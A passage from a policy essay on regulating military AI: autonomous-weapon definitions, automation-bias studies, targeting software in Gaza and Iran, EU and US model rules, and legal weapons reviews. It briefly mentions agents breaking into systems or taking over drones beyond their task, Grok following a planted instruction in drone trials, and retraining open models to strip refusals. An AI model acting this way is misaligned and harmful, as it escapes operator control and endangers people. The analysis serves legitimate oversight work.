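| What the officer does | Pentagon directive | Geneva text | ICRC definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the evidence | Semi-autonomous | Excluded | Not autonomous |
| Approves a queue in seconds | Semi-autonomous | Probably excluded | Probably not autonomous |
| Lets the countdown run | Autonomous | Covered | Autonomous |

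A headquarters where operators hurriedly approve an agent's choice of targets is difficult to classify. Under the directive, an operator has to decide which targets to engage, but the glossary sets no minimum time for that decision and does not require the operator to look at any evidence, so a click is enough. The directive separately requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for semi-autonomous weapons too, so the headquarters could break the directive without turning its drones into autonomous weapons.

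The Geneva text is slightly stricter, at least as the chair explained it, because the people involved in an attack must "have themselves determined" the target. An officer who clicks without looking has arguably only accepted what the agent determined. The state using the software would reply that accepting a target is a way of determining it, and paragraph 25 has no standard for how much attention the officer must pay. Under the ICRC's definition, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or know the specific target, whereas the hurried officer at least has the target's coordinates on the screen. The ICRC's argument for new rules applies to this officer more clearly than its definition does, because the ICRC holds that people must judge whether each attack is lawful.

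The system with the countdown is an autonomous weapon under all three definitions, because an officer who stays silent has not intervened. The directive would classify it as operator-supervised, provided the officer can stop a strike in time, and would require senior review before anyone could use it against people.

The only difference between the hurried headquarters and the one with the countdown is whether a strike goes ahead when the officer does nothing. An officer who approves 300 targets in a shift without opening the evidence contributes about as much judgment as one who lets 300 countdowns expire, yet only the system with the countdown counts as an autonomous weapon. An army that wanted to avoid the reviews for autonomous weapons could keep the approval button and train its officers to press it quickly.

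### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Experiments suggest that the effect is real but varies widely with the task and the people.

The largest effects come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

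| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before any advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. But they were not soldiers, and because the image no longer showed its mark, they had nothing to check the robot's advice against. The result is most relevant to an officer who has a queue of coordinates and no evidence to check them against.

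In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each participant answered, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then check the aircraft's features against the advice and answer again. In the easier rounds, where all the features were at least partly visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right. A statistical model estimated the rates at about 8 and 18 per cent when the advice was wrong.

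These results are much more encouraging and suggest that training helps, but the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They were far more accurate in the practice rounds, and the public had answered three years earlier, in the survey of 9,000 adults reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

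Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI, because the number of trials suggests it includes people whose first answer already matched the advice. Distrust of correct advice can still lead to deaths, and the paper cites the case of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's computer identification of the aircraft as civilian.

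Officers may defer to people just as readily. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. No comparison group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the robot was about as persuasive as the person, which weakens the idea that advice from software is uniquely hard to resist. Agent C's advantage to an army is the number of targets it can propose, since no human analyst could send an officer hundreds a day.

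None of these experiments tested a countdown. It may work worse than a queue, because people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, according to studies cited by Kahn and colleagues. An officer may be more reluctant to press a button that kills someone than to let a countdown run out. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Improving agent C could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

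### Targeting software in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried target approval concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli forces used in Gaza to find suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts checked every target independently.

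Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required before a strike. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, still cites media investigations that found Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets.

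The disagreement affects which rules to choose. If officers had only seconds to study each file, a rule that gave them more time and evidence might have saved lives. But if commanders had decided to accept weak evidence, officers could have spent an hour on each file and still approved the same strikes.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war against Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. After three weeks, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor, 2026). Senior officials said Maven helped choose the weapons as well as the targets (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

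The pace of 1,000 targets in a day does not show how long anyone spent on a particular strike. One person approving them all would have 86 seconds for each, but many officers share the work, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The evidence is clearer that fewer people now handle each target, which leaves fewer who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that in earlier trials, 20 people in an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

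According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. If that is true, the system he described was not an autonomous weapon under any of the three definitions, regardless of how much of the work Maven did.

The most disputed strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016.

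Accounts of the cause differ:

- Defense One (2026) argued in March that Maven lets the targeting process run faster than people can validate it.
- Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and old data. Unless reviewers compared older satellite photos with current ones, they had little reason to doubt that the site was military.
- Lawfare pointed to the Pentagon's own choices, noting that under President Biden the department had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm.
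- Bloomberg reported in September on an internal Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. They listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to a summary by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

These explanations are compatible, and the Pentagon's review, as Bloomberg described it, combines most of them. How much the AI contributed is still unresolved. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped but a human had probably made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its review by then.

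Minab also shows that even the careful headquarters could make a mistake. An officer who studied the file would still have seen a military building if the file was ten years old. Studying the file helps only if the evidence is current and comes from somewhere other than the agent's own summary. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Software that compares old and new satellite images might well have detected the fence, but it also gives the officer a second machine output to trust.

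### Two proposals for the Pentagon's definition

Bondar and Mande proposed a new definition in July 2026, after the White House ordered an update of the directive. They argue that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition, although the decision to strike increasingly happens in the software that commands it. They would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can select and engage targets after activation with no further input from a human operator, whether it is inside a munition or runs as software that commands one.

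The proposal would settle a dispute that could arise over the countdown. The maker of the drones could say that they only fly to coordinates someone else has chosen, like an ordinary guided munition. The maker of the software could say that it sells maps and messages. The current directive probably covers the drones and software together, but it does not define "weapon system", so a lawyer could argue that the software is not part of one. Under the proposal, the software would be an autonomous weapon system in its own right and would need approval even if the army later bought different drones.

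The proposal would not cover agent C in either the careful or the hurried headquarters, because an officer approves each target in both. It also would not cover Maven as Cooper described it. The proposal applies to software that no longer needs a person, which Bondar and Mande expect soon. But the disputes over Gaza and Iran concern software that people were supposed to be checking.

The paper describes the scope of its proposal much more broadly than the definition does. The directive would apply to every agent in military use "whose actions can lead to a kill", and to those that could cause destruction. Agent C clearly fits that description. So do an agent that decides which battery receives the next delivery of shells and one that schedules bomber repairs, since the actions of both can lead to a kill. Agent A, the cyber agent, would fit too, although the definition excludes it because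 it commands no munition.

Neither passage works well for agent C. If the definition controls, it excludes logistics tools but also software that recommends targets. If the broader description controls, the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to review supply software. They would probably approve it in bulk, which would weaken the reviews for everything else. A workable rule would have to single out software that proposes particular targets or matches them with weapons. The House clause on AI that influences decisions about force comes closer to this, though "materially influence" could also cover weather forecasts.

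Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, would rather keep the directive's categories and have the Pentagon clarify how they apply to current weapons and to new uses such as Scale AI's "agentic warfare". Much like CSIS, Tan thinks individual weapons may become parts of a larger network, and that autonomy may then lie mainly outside the weapon. But Tan considers it more important than CSIS does to have a stable vocabulary that soldiers, companies, legislators and the public all understand, partly because contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

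Tan's approach carries less risk for the directive as a whole, since several bills in Congress already copy the directive's wording. Its weakness is that the Pentagon could clarify the directive to exclude software like agent C as decision support, which would not make anyone check the targets. For agent C, I think it is better to leave the definition of an autonomous weapon roughly as it is and write separate duties for software that recommends targets. Calling such software a weapon would blur the difference between an officer who checks the targets and one who doesn't, which the rules need to protect.

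### Rules on military AI beyond weapons

Some international instruments already cover decision support because they apply to military AI in general. The broadest is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It expressly covers decision-support systems, intelligence software and payroll systems, so it applies to agent C whether or not agent C is a weapon.

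Under the declaration, states should give military AI explicit, well-defined uses and test it throughout its life. Senior officials should oversee applications with serious consequences, and armed forces should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. States should also train the people who "use or approve the use of" military AI, a description that closely fits agent C's officer, to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

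The declaration uses "should" throughout and is not legally binding. It has no inspectors, and it does not specify how long an officer must look at a target or what evidence the screen must show. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it as of October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues, but China and Russia had not. The United States, which led the declaration, later used Maven in the Iran war, and officials involved in its own review reportedly blamed over-reliance on AI for part of what happened at Minab.

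A May 2025 draft of the Geneva text also told states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. But it applies only to weapons that can select and attack targets without a person, so it would cover the countdown linked to drones but not the hurried queue, even though an officer's bias can do as much harm there.

The UN General Assembly has also adopted resolutions on AI in the military domain. The first, in December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views in a report. A further resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The resolutions are not binding and contain no rules on how people should approve targets.

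According to *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026), states again discussed a range of arms issues in New York in the autumn of 2026. No binding rules on military AI appear to have followed by early December. Campaigners have mostly focused on autonomous weapons instead. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) links "military AI more broadly" to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza, but the treaty the campaign calls for would cover only autonomous weapons systems. Even if states agreed to it, the treaty would probably not cover a headquarters that used agent C with a human crew.

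## Rules attached to the model or its developer

The definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude, or probably exclude, agents A and D, and agent C when a human crew fires the weapon. But these agents run on the same commercial model as agent B, so a lawmaker who wanted to cover all four could set requirements for that model, or for the company that trained it, before anyone connects it to a tool.

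### The case for starting with the model

Few organisations can train the strongest models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* attributes the rise of general-purpose AI to a few powerful actors with substantial money and expertise. A regulator can monitor a dozen developers far more easily than the thousands of companies and military units that build agents on their models. The developers also know how to test a model thoroughly, which many of those building agents do not.

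Every product built on a model has the model's abilities. If the model can break into a server, so can agent A, agent D and any office assistant with a command line. A developer who trains the model not to enter systems without permission improves all of these products at once. This training matters most for agent D and the supply agent that takes over a camp's drones, because a duty that begins at assembly or use would come too late for them.

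If a company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, a rule for that model has to take effect before release. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and no later order will get the copies back. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can still switch it off after release.

### How the EU defines a model

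The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the main law that regulates models separately from the products people build with them. Its definition in Article 3 covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems, regardless of the developer's purpose. Under Recital 97, in the act's preamble, the notion of a model should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems", a distinction close to the one between a model and an assembled system.

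Developers of models "with systemic risk" have stricter duties. They have to evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities. It is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take 10,000 chips just under 12 days if each performed a thousand trillion operations per second. The Commission can also add a model to the class by its own decision and change the threshold.

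The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

Raising the threshold would have a drawback, though. The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. Without the fixed threshold, a model that can run agent A today might leave the class in a year or two, even though it could still run agent A just as well.

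The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July but left the definition of a model and the threshold unchanged. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but the Commission could enforce the duties on models from August 2026. Agent D would probably not count as high-risk, because checking invoices is not among the uses the act lists. For such an agent, the duties on its model may be the act's most important protection.

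### Models sold to civilians and armies

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The 2026 amendments did not change this wording. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armed forces.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on how a system is used. Under Recital 24, a system that a company sells to civilians falls outside the act when an army uses it for military purposes, with or without modification. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for such purposes, which is narrower than the law. The act would not cover an army's use of a commercial office assistant to plan strikes, even though the assistant was not designed for war. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military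 AI Entering Civilian Life* raises the question of who decides where civilian AI ends and military use begins, and under Recital 24 it is largely the user.

The military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while two other exclusions in the same article, for scientific research and for development before release, cover "AI systems or AI models". A court could reasonably conclude that the military exclusion was deliberately limited to systems. A company that sells one model to banks and armies would then keep all its duties as the model's developer, even though the army's system was exempt.

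In May 2026, eight leading AI companies agreed to deploy their technology on the US Department of War's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Those that also sell general-purpose models in Europe have duties there, regardless of how the department uses the same models.

A model sold only to defence ministries is a harder case. On a literal reading, the company has still placed a model on the EU market. But the act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, and a ministry would probably rely on that. Data protection law may still apply to the contractor because, according to Verfassungsblog, the courts limit the national security exemption for personal data to purely governmental authorities.

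If a European army ran agent B, the act would require the developer to look for risks to public security in the model, but it would not require anyone to test the system that drops the grenades. Recital 24 justifies this exclusion partly on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. For autonomous weapons, that framework is still mostly the general law of war.

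The 2026 amendments changed who supervises whom. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model. If a different company builds the agent, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities usually supervise the agent. In that case, Agent D's break-in could involve two regulators, each responsible for only part of the system.

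### What the United States did in 2026

The US government acted mainly through executive orders and letters to companies. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for a voluntary government review. The review can last up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

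The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check where the government draws the line or whether it treats companies alike. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to release the framework.

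Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any non-US national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export even if it happens inside the United States. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the company disabled all access, presumably because it could not quickly separate American users from everyone else. The government has not published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

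The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models". So the controls applied to the models, regardless of how people used them. But the Brennan Center describes Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5, which suggests that the two differ mostly in their safeguards.

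The way the episode ended also makes it harder to distinguish the model from the system. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. If those were filters on what users could ask, the government had restricted a model and then accepted a change to the software around it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

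Companies also limited their own releases under pressure. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become a licensing regime.

The commitments that AI companies signed with the White House on 29 September apply to the companies themselves. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

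| Measure | What it attaches to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic risk | The model, through its developer | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| US order of 2 June | An unreleased model | Voluntary review before release |
| US export controls of 12 June | Two named models | A licence before foreigners get access |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A model and its list of customers | Vetted customers first |
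| Commitments of September | The firm | A safety team and an outside auditor |

A rule on the firm can cover models that the company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were running inside OpenAI's own tests. Such a rule also does not depend on a threshold that the next model may make obsolete. But an auditor who examines OpenAI's procedures learns little about what a battalion has built with OpenAI's model.

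Rules that name one model or company are also easy to abuse. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the administration as relying on broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the June controls had less to do with danger than with the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Outsiders cannot test that suspicion while the directive remains secret. By contrast, a company can work out for itself whether the EU's computing threshold applies, although the threshold is crude.

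### What a capability rating measures

Developers also rate their models by capability, because computing power is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. This second ability is roughly what agent A's commander asks for. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

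OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the UK's AI Security Institute thinks its own tests on a simulated network support that rating.

To test a model's cyber capabilities, testers have to run it in a loop and give it a command line. They also choose its attack programs, time and budget, and decide whether to leave its safeguards on. They are therefore testing an assembled system, much like agent A, rather than the model alone. The classified US benchmark and any EU evaluation must involve the same choices.

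This makes the ratings stronger evidence of danger than of safety. Someone can certainly build a dangerous system with a model that passes, but a model that fails might still pass with better tools or ten times the budget. Evaluators should therefore use the best tools and largest budget that a serious attacker could be expected to have, and retest when those improve.

Even a perfect model rating would reflect the danger of some agents better than others. Agent A is dangerous mainly because its model is good at breaking into networks, and a cyber rating measures that skill. Most of the danger in agent B comes from the munitions, which no test of the model will detect. Its model needs to recognise a lorry, follow an order and call a tool, as a warehouse robot's might. A rule that restricted every model with those abilities would restrict nearly all models.

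### Objections and replies

Defenders need the same abilities as attackers. To fix its software, a company needs a model that can find the flaws and, often, show that they are exploitable. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, customers who used them to protect networks also lost access.

A rule can require safeguards without banning the underlying capability. The EU's 2026 amendments do this for AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Companies may develop the capability, but they may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for network break-ins. It would probably work quite well for agent D, whose developer never wanted the break-in. But safeguards that let a bank test its own network have to distinguish the bank from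 an intruder, and the model alone cannot establish who the customer is or what permission they have.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem. Stratfor warns that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba already publish the weights of strong models. An army that cannot buy a restricted model can download one of these. If the army retrains the model to remove refusals, the EU rules will rarely treat it as the developer of a new model. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat it as one only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes far less.

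Model rules can still give defenders time to repair their systems if the best open models are months behind the best closed ones. This helps against agent A, which relies on unfixed flaws, but not much against agent B, because a somewhat older model can still recognise a lorry.

States can also train their own models. The EU duties begin when someone places a model on the market, which the act defines as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A defence ministry that trained a model for its own use would therefore seem to have no such duties, even without the military exclusion. But training a leading model is expensive, and even the Pentagon, with the largest military budget in the world, is buying from commercial developers. Rules on those developers would affect much of what armed forces use today, though a government that found the rules inconvenient would have a reason to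 build its own models.

The last objection is that the law of war judges particular attacks, and a model has no target, place or time. The practical limits in the Geneva text can't be applied to a model for the same reason. A lawyer could review agent B's mission at the bridge, but the model's weights alone don't specify an attack to review.

A developer can still give that lawyer useful information, such as how often the model misidentifies vehicles, whether it stops when told to, and how its behaviour changes between versions. The EU's amended act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's builder on the information, technical access and help it will provide. This duty does not cover exclusively military systems, so an army that wants the information has to negotiate for it. A similar duty towards armed forces would make legal reviews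 of systems like agent B more reliable.

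## Rules attached to the assembled system

Weapons law has long assessed weapons as assembled systems. A warhead may be lawful on a missile that homes in on a warship but unlawful on a rocket too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city, so reviewers have to consider the warhead and the guidance together. The same reasoning applies to an AI model, whose weights do not determine how large an explosion will be or where it will happen. Once someone connects the model to six quadcopters and a supply of grenades, a tester can measure the blast, check what the cameras show at night and count how often the agent picks the wrong vehicle.

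### How a legal review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state reviewing a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) reports that some states negotiating the Protocol proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but that the proposal did not win wide support. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons, and no outside body checks the result.

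The article does not set out a procedure, but a thorough review would go roughly as follows:

1. Lawyers decide whether the item needs a review at all. The Protocol does not define "new", "weapon", "means" or "method", so this step can be contentious.
2. They establish how the item works and what its normal or expected use will be.
3. They look for a treaty that bans or restricts this kind of weapon, such as those on anti-personnel mines or blinding lasers.
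4. They apply the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a military target.
5. If the system helps to choose targets, they check whether it can be used within the rules on attacks, which protect civilians from direct attack and from excessive harm.
6. They report that the weapon is prohibited, lawful, or lawful under stated conditions.

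The fifth step is unusual because lawyers reviewing a rifle can leave the rules on attacks to the soldier who will fire it. A 2021 article by Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi, also called *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, finds that reviews of AI used in targeting must also cover those rules. States also differ on which other law to include. A contributor to an ICRC blog (2019) saw no reasonable disagreement that the law of war belongs in a review, but noted that some states were still considering whether human rights law does too.

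If a legal review finds that the expected use of a weapon is unlawful, the project should stop. Even if the review finds the use lawful, officials can still reject the weapon for other reasons. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) argues that reviewers should identify the conditions under which an army can use a military AI system lawfully, not just answer yes or no, because lawfulness often depends more on the circumstances of use than on the design.

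### States outside the Protocol

Article 36 formally binds only the parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both review weapons under national policy, without conceding that a treaty or custom obliges them to. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a legal review when the armed services intend to acquire, procure or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. The review must cover domestic as well as international law, so its written scope is at least as broad as that of an Article 36 review.

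Goussac and Liivoja also derive a duty from Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which bind practically every state. In that article, states undertake to respect the conventions and to ensure respect for them. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state that fields military AI without asking whether it can be used lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. This duty would apply whether or not the software counts as a weapon and would continue after the software enters service, so it could cover agent C, which only proposes targets, and a model whose supplier updates it every month. The argument fits the purpose of the conventions, but Article 1 does not mention reviews, and a government that denies any customary duty to conduct them may well reject this duty too.

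States can also choose to review more than the law requires. The Lieber Institute article recommends assessing the functions of a system that international law regulates, instead of arguing about whether the system is a weapon. Under that approach, states would review both agent A and agent C.

### Reviewing agent B

An army's lawyers may already have approved agent B's quadcopters and grenades for use by soldiers, but no weapons lawyer has reviewed the model, which is an office product. If the lawyers review each part separately, every part may pass, but they would miss the important change, which is that software now decides what the grenades fall on. They therefore have to review the combination as the new weapon.

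Lawyers could check compliance with the treaty bans quickly, because the bans depend on the grenade. They would check, for example, that its fragments show up on X-rays. The rule on unnecessary suffering also depends on the grenade, which causes the same wounds whether a soldier or an agent releases it.

The rule against indiscriminate weapons is harder to apply. A hovering quadcopter can drop a grenade on a particular lorry, so soldiers can aim the hardware. Whether they can direct the whole system at military targets depends on how well the model recognises vehicles in rain, in darkness and under canvas covers. The lawyers can't judge that from a description, so they need test results.

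The rules on attacks also require someone to tell a supply lorry from a farmer's, call off a strike when people approach on foot, and judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That last judgment involves weighing values, and no recognition test can show that a model does it properly. A review could keep the question from arising by approving agent B only for use against military vehicles, on roads without civilian traffic, while an officer watches the cameras and can stop a strike.

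The biggest obstacle comes earlier, when the lawyers try to establish the expected use of a system that accepts any order. The army would first have to list the kinds of order it expects to give, and the approval would cover only those. A commander who typed a different kind of order would be using an unreviewed weapon, even with the same equipment.

### What the file must describe

An approval is useful only if someone can later check that the system in the field is the one the lawyers approved. For agent B, the file would need at least seven entries:

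| Entry | What it records | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release and its settings | The supplier swaps in a new release under the old name |
| Instructions | The standing instructions and the permitted kinds of order | A new line that treats unlit lorries as hostile |
| Tools | Launch, move, read camera, release munition | Access to intelligence reports |
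| Permissions | The area, the hours and the actions that need approval | Standing approval for strikes |
| Sensors | Daylight cameras | Thermal cameras, which may not show painted markings |
| Munitions | One small grenade per drone | A larger charge |
| Human role | Who gives orders, who watches and who can stop a strike | One officer watches four bridges instead of one |

The settings belong in the file because changing them can reverse a result. In Ramos Silva and Burke's drone trials, switching off reasoning made Grok follow a planted instruction that it otherwise refused. A file that gave only the model's name would not distinguish between these two configurations.

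The first entry may be hard to keep accurate. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps updating the product, usually through a cloud platform. Traditional procurement assumes a fixed, finished product. Unless the contract ties the supplier to one release, the file may soon describe an outdated version of the system.

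### Which changes need a new review

Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This test is easy to apply to a larger explosive charge, which needs a review, or a new battery, which does not. It is harder to apply to changes in models and instructions. Nobody can tell from reading one changed sentence how it will affect which lorries the agent attacks, so the army has to test the changed system to find out whether it must review it.

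The Pentagon's directive requires checks that critical safety features have not degraded whenever a weapon is changed after its initial operational tests. Testers also look for new "operating states", such as a search mode or an attack mode. The Pentagon's head of operational testing directs additional tests of each new or revised state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

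Engineers can list a missile's states, but Agent B has no such list because it can go from watching a road to attacking a lorry through any series of steps the model writes. Its builder could impose one with software outside the model that allows only three states (watching, warning and attacking) and requires fixed conditions before the agent attacks. The directive's rules could then apply to those states and conditions, and the software would stay the same when the army replaced the model.

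The safest rule for the model itself is to treat every new release as a significant change until the army has repeated the same tests and got similar results. The drawback is the amount of testing this would take. States could write the rule into the instrument they are now due to "elaborate, by consensus". Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that they settled on "elaborate" after Russia refused "negotiate".

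### How many tests are enough

Neither the December draft nor the directive sets an acceptable failure rate. The directive calls for tests to a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement, and assigns the department's research office to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". An army might, for instance, set a limit for agent B of fewer than one mistaken attack per 1,000 encounters with a vehicle.

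If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, testers can reject any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot reject, the 95 per cent upper bound, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

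To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, it needs about 4,740 trials in total. If engineers then fix the fault, they have changed the system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

All this is for a single configuration. An army that uses five model releases with four combinations of camera and munition has 20 configurations, and testing each separately takes about 60,000 clean trials. If the army spread 3,000 trials evenly over all 20, a clean result would be evidence about the average error rate, but the upper bound for any one configuration, with 150 trials, would be 3/150, or 2 per cent. One configuration could still attack the wrong vehicle in one of every 50 encounters, even if the other 19 never did.

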